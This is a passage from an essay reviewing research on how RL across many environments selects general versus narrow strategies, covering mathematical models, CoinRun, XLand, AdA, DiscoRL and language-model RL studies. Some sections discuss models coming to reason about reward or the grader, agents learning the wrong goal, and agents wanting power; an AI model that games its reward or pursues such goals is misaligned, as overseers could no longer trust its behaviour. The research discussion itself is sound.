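A dot means rate of change, each λ is a learning speed, and each T is a transfer fraction, equal to 1 within an environment. The equations describe, in order, how often the model uses the general pattern, its skill at that pattern, and its skill at the narrow rule. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

If all E environments are alike and a fraction τ of learning transfers between any two, each sum is the one-environment term multiplied by 1 + τ(E−1), the same factor as in the earlier count of effective practice. Training on many environments is then like training on one, except that adding environments speeds up the learning of whatever transfers, while the rest is learned at the same speed as before.

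Suppose the earlier numbers still apply, with a fixed at 0.6. The narrow rule climbs from 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.6, and its learning speed is one hundredth of that for z. Suppose also that 5% of each change in the use of the general pattern transfers, while none of the narrow skill does. In one environment, a general pattern that starts at 2% of rollouts ends at about 2.4%. With 109 environments, it ends at more than half. A pattern that starts at 0.2% needs about 1,225 environments to reach that share.

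*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity and finds that it rises as the general pattern's initial probability falls, along a nearly straight line on log-log axes. In the reconstructed equations, this happens because the pattern's growth while it is rare depends on its probability multiplied by the number of environments. Ten times as many environments therefore roughly make up for a pattern that is ten times rarer.

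The essay assumes that training continues until it converges. With a fixed budget, spreading rollouts over more environments slows every part of the competition equally and does not change which strategy eventually wins, but training may well end before any strategy has won.

Training on more environments can also favour the narrow rules, if skill at using those rules transfers between environments better than skill at using the general pattern. This may happen with programming environments that share a language and a test format, although a rule that works in all of them is no longer very narrow.

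The essay also simulated environments that differ from one another, representing them as points in an abstract space. It made transfer between environments decline with distance and drew starting probabilities and learning speeds at random. The relation between rarity and critical diversity had much the same shape whether the space had four dimensions or a hundred. The simulations give little indication of how many environments a real training run would need, because the essay rescaled distances to keep the thresholds within a manageable range.

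### Assumptions behind the critical diversity

The result depends on several assumptions, most of which *Physics of RL* acknowledges:

- On average, the general pattern starts out more successful than the narrow rules.
- It transfers at least as well as they do.
- Contributions from different environments simply add up.
- Every rollout uses either the general pattern or a narrow rule, never a mixture.
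- One number per environment captures how inclined the model is to use the general pattern.
- Practice at one way of doing the task does not improve the other.
- Both can eventually reach the same maximum reward.
- The general pattern costs nothing to use.

The model's result depends mostly on its assumptions about initial success and transfer. Someone who doubts that general patterns win will probably doubt one of these assumptions, and the model gives no evidence for either. It does show how large the advantage and the transfer must be for a general pattern to win, given how rare the pattern is.

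Relaxing the other assumptions can push the result either way. A model that reasons about reward would surely still use what it has learned about the task, so practice at the local skill should also help the general pattern. According to the essay, this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. One commenter raised the opposite possibility, that thinking about reward only adds a step on top of the local skill. That step would take effort and bring little benefit, so training should just improve the local skill. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well without being a form of reward-seeking. The equations cover one general pattern at a time and do not determine which of several would win.

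The skill gap, a−b, is the weak point when the model is applied to motivations. If two motivations lead to equally good behaviour in every environment, a−b is zero everywhere, and adding environments gives neither an advantage. Reasoning about the grader could have an advantage where the instructions are vague or the scoring is odd, but may have none where the task is clear.

These quantities can be measured in principle. *Physics of RL* proposes fine-tuning a language model to reason about reward more often, running RL on each environment separately, and recording how far the resulting changes spread to the other environments. Training on increasingly large sets of environments would then test whether a rarer pattern needs more environments.

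### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A single success rate combines two things: whether a strategy suits the problem, and how well the model carries it out. Cheng and colleagues separate them. In their model, a language model faced with a problem x first picks a strategy s from a fixed library and then writes an answer y:

$$\pi(s,y\mid x) = \pi(s\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,s)$$

For each problem, some strategies are valid and the rest never earn reward. RL adjusts both stages, with a small penalty (weight β) for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, training would leave only the valid strategies that were most common at the start, through the same feedback that Geodesic describes.

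What happens on a new problem x′ depends on how much it resembles the training problems. Each problem has a fixed list of numerical features, and the overlap c(x′, x_i) measures how much of a change in preferences on training problem x_i carries over to x′. A strategy's support on x′ adds up the overlaps with the training problems for which it is valid:

$$\text{support}_s(x') = \sum_{i:\ s\ \text{valid for}\ x_i} c(x',x_i)$$

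Let S(x′) be the set of strategies that share the highest support. The central result, Theorem 4.1, covers training that runs to completion as β shrinks towards zero. The trained model then uses only strategies in S(x′), and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(s\mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(s\mid x')}{\sum_{k\in S(x')}\pi_0(k\mid x')}\quad\text{for } s\in S(x'),\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

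Suppose, as an invented example, that the base model uses derivation with probability 0.6, enumeration with 0.3 and case analysis with 0.1. If derivation and case analysis tie for the highest support in training, their probabilities become 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.1/0.7 = 0.143, and enumeration falls to zero. The model gets slightly better at a task that requires case analysis, but it can no longer solve one that requires enumeration, which it used to solve in up to 30% of attempts. In practice it has forgotten how to do that task, even though its ability to enumerate is undamaged.

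A strategy with less support loses all its weight only in the limit as β approaches zero. For a fixed β, the proof gives each strategy a weight close to its base probability times exp(support/β). If enumeration has a support of 0.9 and the others have 1, it keeps a 13.6% share at β = 0.1 but almost nothing at β = 0.01. A small difference in support can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the penalty.

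The support formula makes the informal argument for general patterns precise. Suppose a new problem has an overlap of 0.8 with one training problem and 0.05 with each of 99 others. A narrow rule valid only for the most similar problem has a support of 0.8. A strategy valid for all 100 has a support of 0.8 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.75, so it wins.

On the training problems, however, generality brings no advantage. The theorem assumes that training problems do not overlap, so every valid strategy has the same support on each of them. A narrow rule that works there keeps any lead it had in the base model. In this mathematical model, the general strategy takes over only on new problems. It does so even where it doesn't work, because support counts past successes regardless of what the new problem requires, so general strategies need not bring general competence.

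The theorem needs strong assumptions. The library contains every strategy from the start, so training can't invent one. The features never change, although RL on a real network can alter how it represents problems and therefore which ones it treats as similar. The theorem also assumes that the network can learn to carry out any valid strategy almost perfectly on the training problems, which removes the skill gap that *Physics of RL* depends on. The theorem therefore describes a case where several strategies all end up working, whereas *Physics of RL* describes one where a general pattern works better for a while.

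The same reasoning gives conditions under which Pass@N rises or falls without RL creating a new strategy. Suppose that RL removes every valid strategy on 10% of a benchmark's problems, and that the base model had more than about a 0.36% chance of picking a valid strategy on at least 97.5% of the benchmark's problems. Then Pass@1024 falls by more than five percentage points, even if Pass@1 rises. Pass@1024 can instead rise when RL makes very rare successes more common.

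### The same mathematics training on two models

To compare this account with real training, Cheng and colleagues ran GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base and from the already instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
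| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Calls to software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on science, planning, temporal common sense and tool use, so training data alone evidently did not determine what transferred. This fits the theorem, in which the outcome also depends on the base model's preferences and on which problems it represents as similar. But the researchers did not measure overlaps or support, so they could not use the theorem to predict which scores would fall.

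Some of the changes may also have little to do with problem-solving strategies. On one ToolUse question, the base Qwen model wrote the single call required. The trained model wrote the same call but then simulated further interaction and repeated it, so the grader marked the response wrong. Qwen's very low initial score on CoQA suggests that part of the gain there came from learning to give answers in a usable form.

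Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model lowered performance more. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen's fell on 10. In the theory, imitation adds support only to the demonstrated strategy, while RL adds support to every valid one, so RL should preserve more of the base model's strategies.

The results on Pass@N were just as mixed. BoxNet is a planning task of moving coloured boxes to their targets. Mathematics training raised Qwen's Pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. Its successes became less frequent but spread over more problems. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from 0 successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

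On AIME 2024, Qwen's Pass@1 doubled after RL, while its Pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. That fall is a difference of two questions out of thirty and could easily be chance, since the base model had answered one of them correctly only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. There is much clearer evidence of a lost strategy in a programming problem where the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After RL on mathematics and 5,000 coding problems, all 1,024 of the model's programs ran out of time. The same training raised Pass@1 on CodeContests, the benchmark that includes this problem, from 19.7% to 31.6%.

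To examine strategies directly, the team collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both the base and the mathematics-trained Qwen models. A language model described the method used in each response and grouped responses that used the same one. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 0.38 to 0.78. On one programming question, half of the base model's responses used binary search over a sorted list, while the rest compared pairs directly or sorted the positions. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Training on mathematics alone thus produced, in a programming task, selection much like the theory describes.

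12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that was absent from the base model's responses to the same question. This isn't good evidence of new strategies, because the base model was sampled only 16 times per question. A route that it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, and one that it takes 1% of the time has an 85% chance. A larger sample of base responses would show how many of these routes were just rare.

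A model can use fewer routes on each question and still use different routes for different questions. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied RL to a model that had learned more than one style of reasoning, using mixtures of evaluation and inversion problems in proportions of 50-50, 75-25 and 90-10. The share of forward-style reasoning ended up close to the share of evaluation problems. RL had taught the model to match the style to the problem, so one style rose overall in the skewed mixtures because the problems that suited it were more common. The growth of a habit such as backtracking may likewise show that the training problems often call for it, without showing that the model now applies it everywhere.

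Cheng and colleagues also used strategy selection to explain how scores grow with compute. If the answers within each strategy no longer improve and there is only one training problem, the probability q of picking a valid strategy grows at a rate roughly proportional to [q(1−q)]². The one-environment equation gives the same growth for p when the skill gap is constant. Over a limited range, the resulting curve resembles both a straight line against the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve that levels off. When they extended the runs from 200 to 350 steps, the straight line predicted the mathematics-only run better, while the run with added coding problems levelled off. Because the theory is consistent with both shapes, a good fit to either is only weak evidence that strategy selection is the cause.

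### What competence at many goals requires

The models above describe how training affects existing patterns. Another kind of theorem describes what a finished agent must have learned, whatever the training method. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved one in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many goals. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

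The setting is a finite environment with fixed probabilities, which the agent can observe completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent a goal, made up of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that one can then recover every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

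$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. An agent needs more accurate knowledge for longer goals, even if it often fails.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a robot has to push a door 100 times and can aim for either at most 30 successful openings or more than 30. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. Repeating the choice with other thresholds shows where the robot switches, which reveals roughly how often the door opens. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only n such goals. This somewhat supports the idea that training on a modest set of simple tasks could force an agent to learn enough about its environment to handle many others.

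The requirement does not apply to agents that only have to bring about an immediate result. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave optimally even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They also tested the recovery method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as they learned to handle longer goals.

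*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can observe only in part, and shows that goals with only two subgoals are enough. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions the premise of uniform competence. It argues that such competence is generally unattainable in a world much larger than the agent, so one can certify the agent's knowledge only of transitions where it has shown that it performs well. This is consistent with an agent that knows some areas accurately and others poorly, and with a model trained on a large but uneven set of environments.

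The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. A lookup table with a good action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Such a table would be far too large for any realistic network, so the theorem still makes some form of shared knowledge more plausible, but that conclusion depends on the network's limited capacity, which the theorem does not assume.

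The theorem takes the agent's goal as an input and assumes that the agent pursues it, so it places almost no constraint on the agent's motivations. An accurate world model would be useful to an agent that wants to help its user, one that wants reward or one that wants power later. Inferring the goal from behaviour is the reverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues note that one can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments.

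## Agents trained from scratch in many simulated worlds

The claim is harder to test on language models, because a general strategy that appears after RL may have come from pretraining. Agents that start with random weights and learn only in a simulator avoid this problem. Their designers can also generate as many tasks as they like and vary the number of tasks while keeping the amount of training fixed.

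### Levels of a single game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent runs from left to right past obstacles, and its only reward is for reaching a coin at the far end. A program generates each level from a random seed, a technique called procedural generation. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved, for two neural network designs.

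| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels | Simpler network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between its success rates on training and new levels below two percentage points. All the agents had the same total amount of experience, so the improvement came from the greater variety of levels. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels encountered about two million, which suggests that those with 100 levels attempted each one roughly 20,000 times.

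The implicit prior also affected how well agents generalised. With 500 training levels, a shallower and a deeper network both solved about 98 or 99% of those levels, but the deeper one solved ten percentage points more of the unseen levels. Penalising large weights and sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one also improved performance on unseen levels.

A harder version of the game, with coins scattered over many platforms, gives some direct evidence that practice transfers between levels. Average reward on the training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 13.8 with about 100,000 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. More levels meant less practice on each, so an agent that only memorised would have kept getting worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to skills that agents learned on some levels and could use on others.

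The number of levels required depended heavily on the task. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap did not close until agents trained on about 128,000. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to 16 games, a benchmark called Procgen, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, restarting from the first level after each failure. These agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

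These experiments support a limited form of the claim, because the agents trained on one game at a time. Jumping whenever an obstacle is close works on any CoinRun level but is useless in most other games. High scores also don't show what the agent is trying to reach, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later moved the coin, they found agents that had learned the wrong goal.

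### Many games in one world

DeepMind's XLand varied the task as well as the layout. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the behaviour of any other players. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees its goal and a first-person view of the world. It earns a point for each of the 900 steps in which the goal is satisfied but doesn't observe the reward.

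Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team filtered them. Before training on a task, the agent and a policy that acted at random each attempted it ten times. The task passed the filter if the agent usually beat the random policy but rarely scored highly, and if the random policy did badly. RL cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears, and the filter partly addresses this by selecting tasks where the agent already has some success. The team trained several agents at once, each with its own filter thresholds, and periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. It repeated this process for five generations, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

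The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never played in training. A single step in the right state is enough to earn some reward, so this is a low bar, but the agent's median score was also higher than that of the reference agents the team used to set the scale.

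Variety was not enough on its own. When the researchers removed the task filter in a later generation, scores on the harder test tasks fell by about 65%. In the first generation, agents with neither the filter nor an extra reward for repeatedly achieving and undoing their goal learned nothing useful.

Some of the agent's behaviour on new tasks looks like a general strategy. In one test, it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them for dozens of seconds, stopping when they happened to form a line with purple in the middle. In another, it had to reach a pyramid on a high floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world the training generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab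 in place and walked up it.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the throwing may have been a fallback habit of disturbing the surroundings when nothing else works, so it is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. Such a habit is still widely useful, and it is the kind of pattern we would expect if the argument is right. But these episodes were selected, so they don't show how often the agent succeeded this way.

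The team also observed a change closer to a disposition than a skill. In one game, an agent could move either of two spheres, only one of which mattered to its opponent's goal. Later versions of the agent increasingly moved the one that did not. This did not consistently raise their reward, and they had never trained on the game, so the tendency must have come from training on other tasks.

### Learning to learn

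*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two loops in meta-reinforcement learning, also called learning to learn. In the outer loop, RL adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the network's changing internal activity stores what has happened so far and guides the agent's next action, so the agent can keep learning a new task after its weights are frozen.

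If the agent gets K attempts at each task m and keeps its memory between them, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right]$$

where R_k is the reward on attempt k, and each action may depend on everything the agent has observed since the first attempt.

Suppose that in each task a prize is behind one of four doors, and the agent can open one door in each of five attempts. The prize stays in place for all five attempts, but its position differs between tasks. An agent that always opens the third door wins 1.25 prizes per task on average. An agent that tries the doors in turn until it finds the prize, then keeps opening that door, wins (5+4+3+2)/4 = 3.5. If the prize were behind the third door in every task, always opening that door would win five, and exploring would waste attempts.

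Variety therefore changes which policy earns the most reward. In the mathematical models of the previous section, a narrow rule could improve until it matched the general pattern, but here no fixed choice of door can match a policy that explores. This makes the case for generality stronger than usual, but memorisation could still work in some sets of worlds. If the colour of the walls revealed the prize's position and there were only fifty colours, the agent could memorise fifty answers instead of learning to explore.

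### Trial and error at the speed of human players

DeepMind tested this idea on a large scale with an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand that make objects change when they touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some of the rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them by experiment. During training, it had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory when the world was reset between attempts.

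The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. Training lasted 100 billion steps and each attempt at a task took at least 75, so the agent could have trained on at most about 5% of the pool. The curriculum kept an archive of the tasks where the agent seemed furthest below its potential, and the agent trained only on those. A newly drawn task replaced the lowest-ranked task in the archive only if the agent seemed to have more room to improve on the new one.

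AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On a typical hand-designed task, it tried different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, until it found a combination that worked, which it then repeated more efficiently. Across 30 such tasks, its median score rose with repeated attempts about as steeply as that of human players, although the humans complained of lag. AdA could also use a demonstration given in the first attempt, although it had never encountered one in training. Learning to adapt did not worsen its first attempts, which were as good as those of an agent trained with only one attempt per task.

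The researchers then removed or reduced parts of the system, usually with a single training run for each version:

- **Memory.** A plain recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a fixed set of numbers, adapted poorly. Letting it look back at stored past states recovered most of the performance of the Transformer that AdA used.
- **Curriculum.** Agents that trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random did much worse, both on the first attempt and after several.
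- **Task variety.** Agents that trained on a pool of 200 million tasks did worse than those with 25 billion, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks.
- **Scale.** Scores rose with network size, from 6 million to 265 million parameters in the Transformer. The gain was greater when the agent had more attempts, so size helped adaptation more than it helped first attempts. But the largest network did worse than one with 23 million parameters unless it began by imitating a smaller trained agent.

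The result on variety is striking because even the smaller pool contained 200 million tasks. But those tasks were built from only 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 sets of goals and rules, compared with 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 sets in the larger pool. The agent therefore had far fewer distinct landscapes and sets of rules to learn from than it had tasks.

The learned procedure also had limits that reflected its training. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about thirteen. When Bauer and colleagues raised the training maximum to 24 attempts and lengthened the agents' memory, the agents kept improving for more than half an hour. AdA also failed a task that humans solved, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

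### Shared physics and controls

The test tasks in all these experiments are "unseen" only in a narrow sense. Every XLand task has the same controls and physics, the same few shapes and colours, and goals built from relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. The same team designed the training generator and the tests. An agent that has learned to move, find objects and carry them already has many of the skills that any new task requires. Cobbe and colleagues similarly noted that shared physics and mechanics in other benchmarks make it plausible that agents will generalise.

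We therefore can't tell from high scores on such tasks whether RL would produce a strategy that works with new physics, new controls or a new form of goal. We also can't tell whether the network contains one general procedure or many narrower ones that together cover the space of tasks. And because XLand agents receive their goal as an input, their success provides little evidence about which goals an agent would acquire if nobody specified one.

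Later work has mostly built other families of tasks with the same kind of overlap. *Kinetix* (2024) trained agents on randomly generated two-dimensional physics tasks and tested them on hand-designed ones. The agents solved most of the small test tasks and some of the medium ones without further training, but progress on the largest was slow and uneven, partly because more of the random training tasks at that size were probably impossible. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the memory-based agent in *METTA* (2026) succeeded up to about 40 percentage points more often than competing methods on families of tasks absent from training, though the arm and its physics were the same as in training.

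Other successors start from pretrained models, which makes it harder to tell whether a strategy came from RL. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent based on Google's Gemini model that practised tasks, mainly navigation, in computer-generated city scenes and also improved in natural landscapes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies meta-RL (learning to learn) to language models, training them on games such as Minesweeper and testing them on others such as Mastermind. These models may have already learned Mastermind strategies from text in pretraining.

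### Learning the update rule itself

A learning rule can transfer between games that share no objects or controls. In ordinary RL, as with GRPO, people write the rule that turns rewards into changes to the network. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* proposed learning the whole rule from data. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises a *Nature* article on DiscoRL, a method that does this on a much larger scale.

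DiscoRL uses a second neural network, the meta-network, as the update rule. It receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions towards them. The meta-network and its targets are random at first. As many agents learn from it in different environments, the system calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the reward they later earned, then adjusts the meta-network to increase that reward. Nobody specifies what the agents' extra predictions should mean, but some of these predictions came to anticipate large rewards.

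The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The researchers froze it and used it to train new agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. For the next version, Disco103, they added these two benchmarks to the training set. They tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that the rule improved as the training environments became more numerous, diverse and complex and as total experience grew. Because these factors increased together from Disco57 to Disco103, comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of variety.

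DiscoRL's design also builds in some of the generality that the claim attributes to selection. All the agents have to use the same meta-network, which does not take the game as direct input, so it has little opportunity to store a separate trick for each game. The result shows that a search over varied environments can find a broadly useful learning rule, but not that RL would select such a rule if narrow alternatives were freely available.

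Independent tests of Disco103 have had mixed results. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used it to train agents alongside a partner that was also learning, a situation that Disco103's own training had not included. In short runs on a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the agent did slightly worse than before with the partner's original, untrained version. In a cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a standard algorithm did very well with their usual partners but scored 2.99 with unfamiliar ones.

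*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used no human-designed games in the discovery process. In each training game, a neural network with random, fixed weights determined how the state changed after each action. Two more random networks determined the reward. One gave more reward for a certain action in each state, and the other scored the state that followed. Gaspard kept 16 games in which a conventional algorithm could learn to beat simple action patterns, and trained a DiscoRL-style rule on them for 225 million steps. The table compares new agents' average scores on six human-designed games after 4 million training steps. DQN is the conventional algorithm, and higher scores are better.

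| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in all six games, even though these games shared no physics, objects or controls with the random games. The effect was small and came from a single discovery run, and the gains were unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN, while the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule. DQN beat GREMLIN in all six games and Disco103 in four, but the agents were small and trained briefly, which may have put Disco103 at a disadvantage.

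Gaspard did not vary the number of training games, so the experiment doesn't show whether more variety would have produced a better rule. Gaspard proposes training one rule on a fixed set of games and another on a steady supply of new ones, with the same total amount of training for each.

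## Controlled experiments on the reasoning strategies language models learn

Researchers have two main ways to check whether a language model learned a strategy from RL or from pretraining. They can sample the base model many times and look for the strategy in its outputs. They can also invent tasks so artificial that pretraining is very unlikely to have covered them, which lets them control what the model knows before RL begins.

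### New strategies or old ones made more frequent

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

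Lucky guesses probably explain little of this. The team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

The team also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity. For a response of T tokens, this is

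$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gives to token number t, given the problem and the tokens before it. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had introduced no new reasoning paths.

This test covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also a blunt measure of novelty, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on three words, each of which the base model would write only one time in 1,000. These three words make the solution a billion times less likely, but they raise its perplexity by only about 2%.

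Unlike RL, training a base model on solutions written by a much stronger model raised its success rate however many attempts it was allowed. The network could evidently learn more strategies than it had learned through RL.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argues the opposite. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it claims that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model does not solve even with extensive sampling. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues studied particular training runs and left open whether much longer ones would extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Sampling also cannot prove that a strategy is absent from the base model, only that it is rare.

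Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied how base models behave before RL. According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, they identified four habits associated with successful self-improvement: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same RL, but training them first on text rich in such habits substantially increased their later gains. These habits are useful in many subjects, so the results fit the claim that RL favours general strategies, but they also suggest that RL depends on earlier training to supply those strategies.

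### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that earlier studies had tested RL on problems base models could already solve, which left little for RL to add. They invented 25 functions that transform strings. One puts each character in quotation marks, and another deletes any character that repeats the one before it. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did.

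Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the individual functions through rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct attempts. The model could see the definitions while it wrote these attempts, but the training examples left them out, so it had to memorise what each function's name meant. RL then trained it to predict the output of one function applied to the output of another, rewarding only the correct final string. The tests used functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

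RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. RL on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs, from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

A language-model judge sorted the responses to three-function problems. Before RL, more than half ignored the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs of functions, none did, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function. The model had therefore learned a strategy that applied to longer chains than it had trained on, but it did not carry it out reliably. A model that combined functions perfectly and applied each with 90% accuracy would solve 73% of the three-function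 problems.

Comparing the models over many attempts helps reconcile these results with those of Yue and colleagues. The starting model often solved single functions and pairs given enough attempts, and its disadvantage on them shrank as the number of attempts grew. On chains of five functions, its disadvantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The effect of RL on the same model can therefore look like mere reweighting on easy problems and like new learning on hard ones.

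The strategy also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks by fine-tuning, then applied RL only to the string task. Accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers was about 17% without RL, 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. Since RL on single functions helped much less, it is unlikely that RL on strings helped merely by improving the format or length of answers. A model trained on pairs but never taught the basics of Countdown failed completely at Countdown.

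### Building shortcuts from single steps

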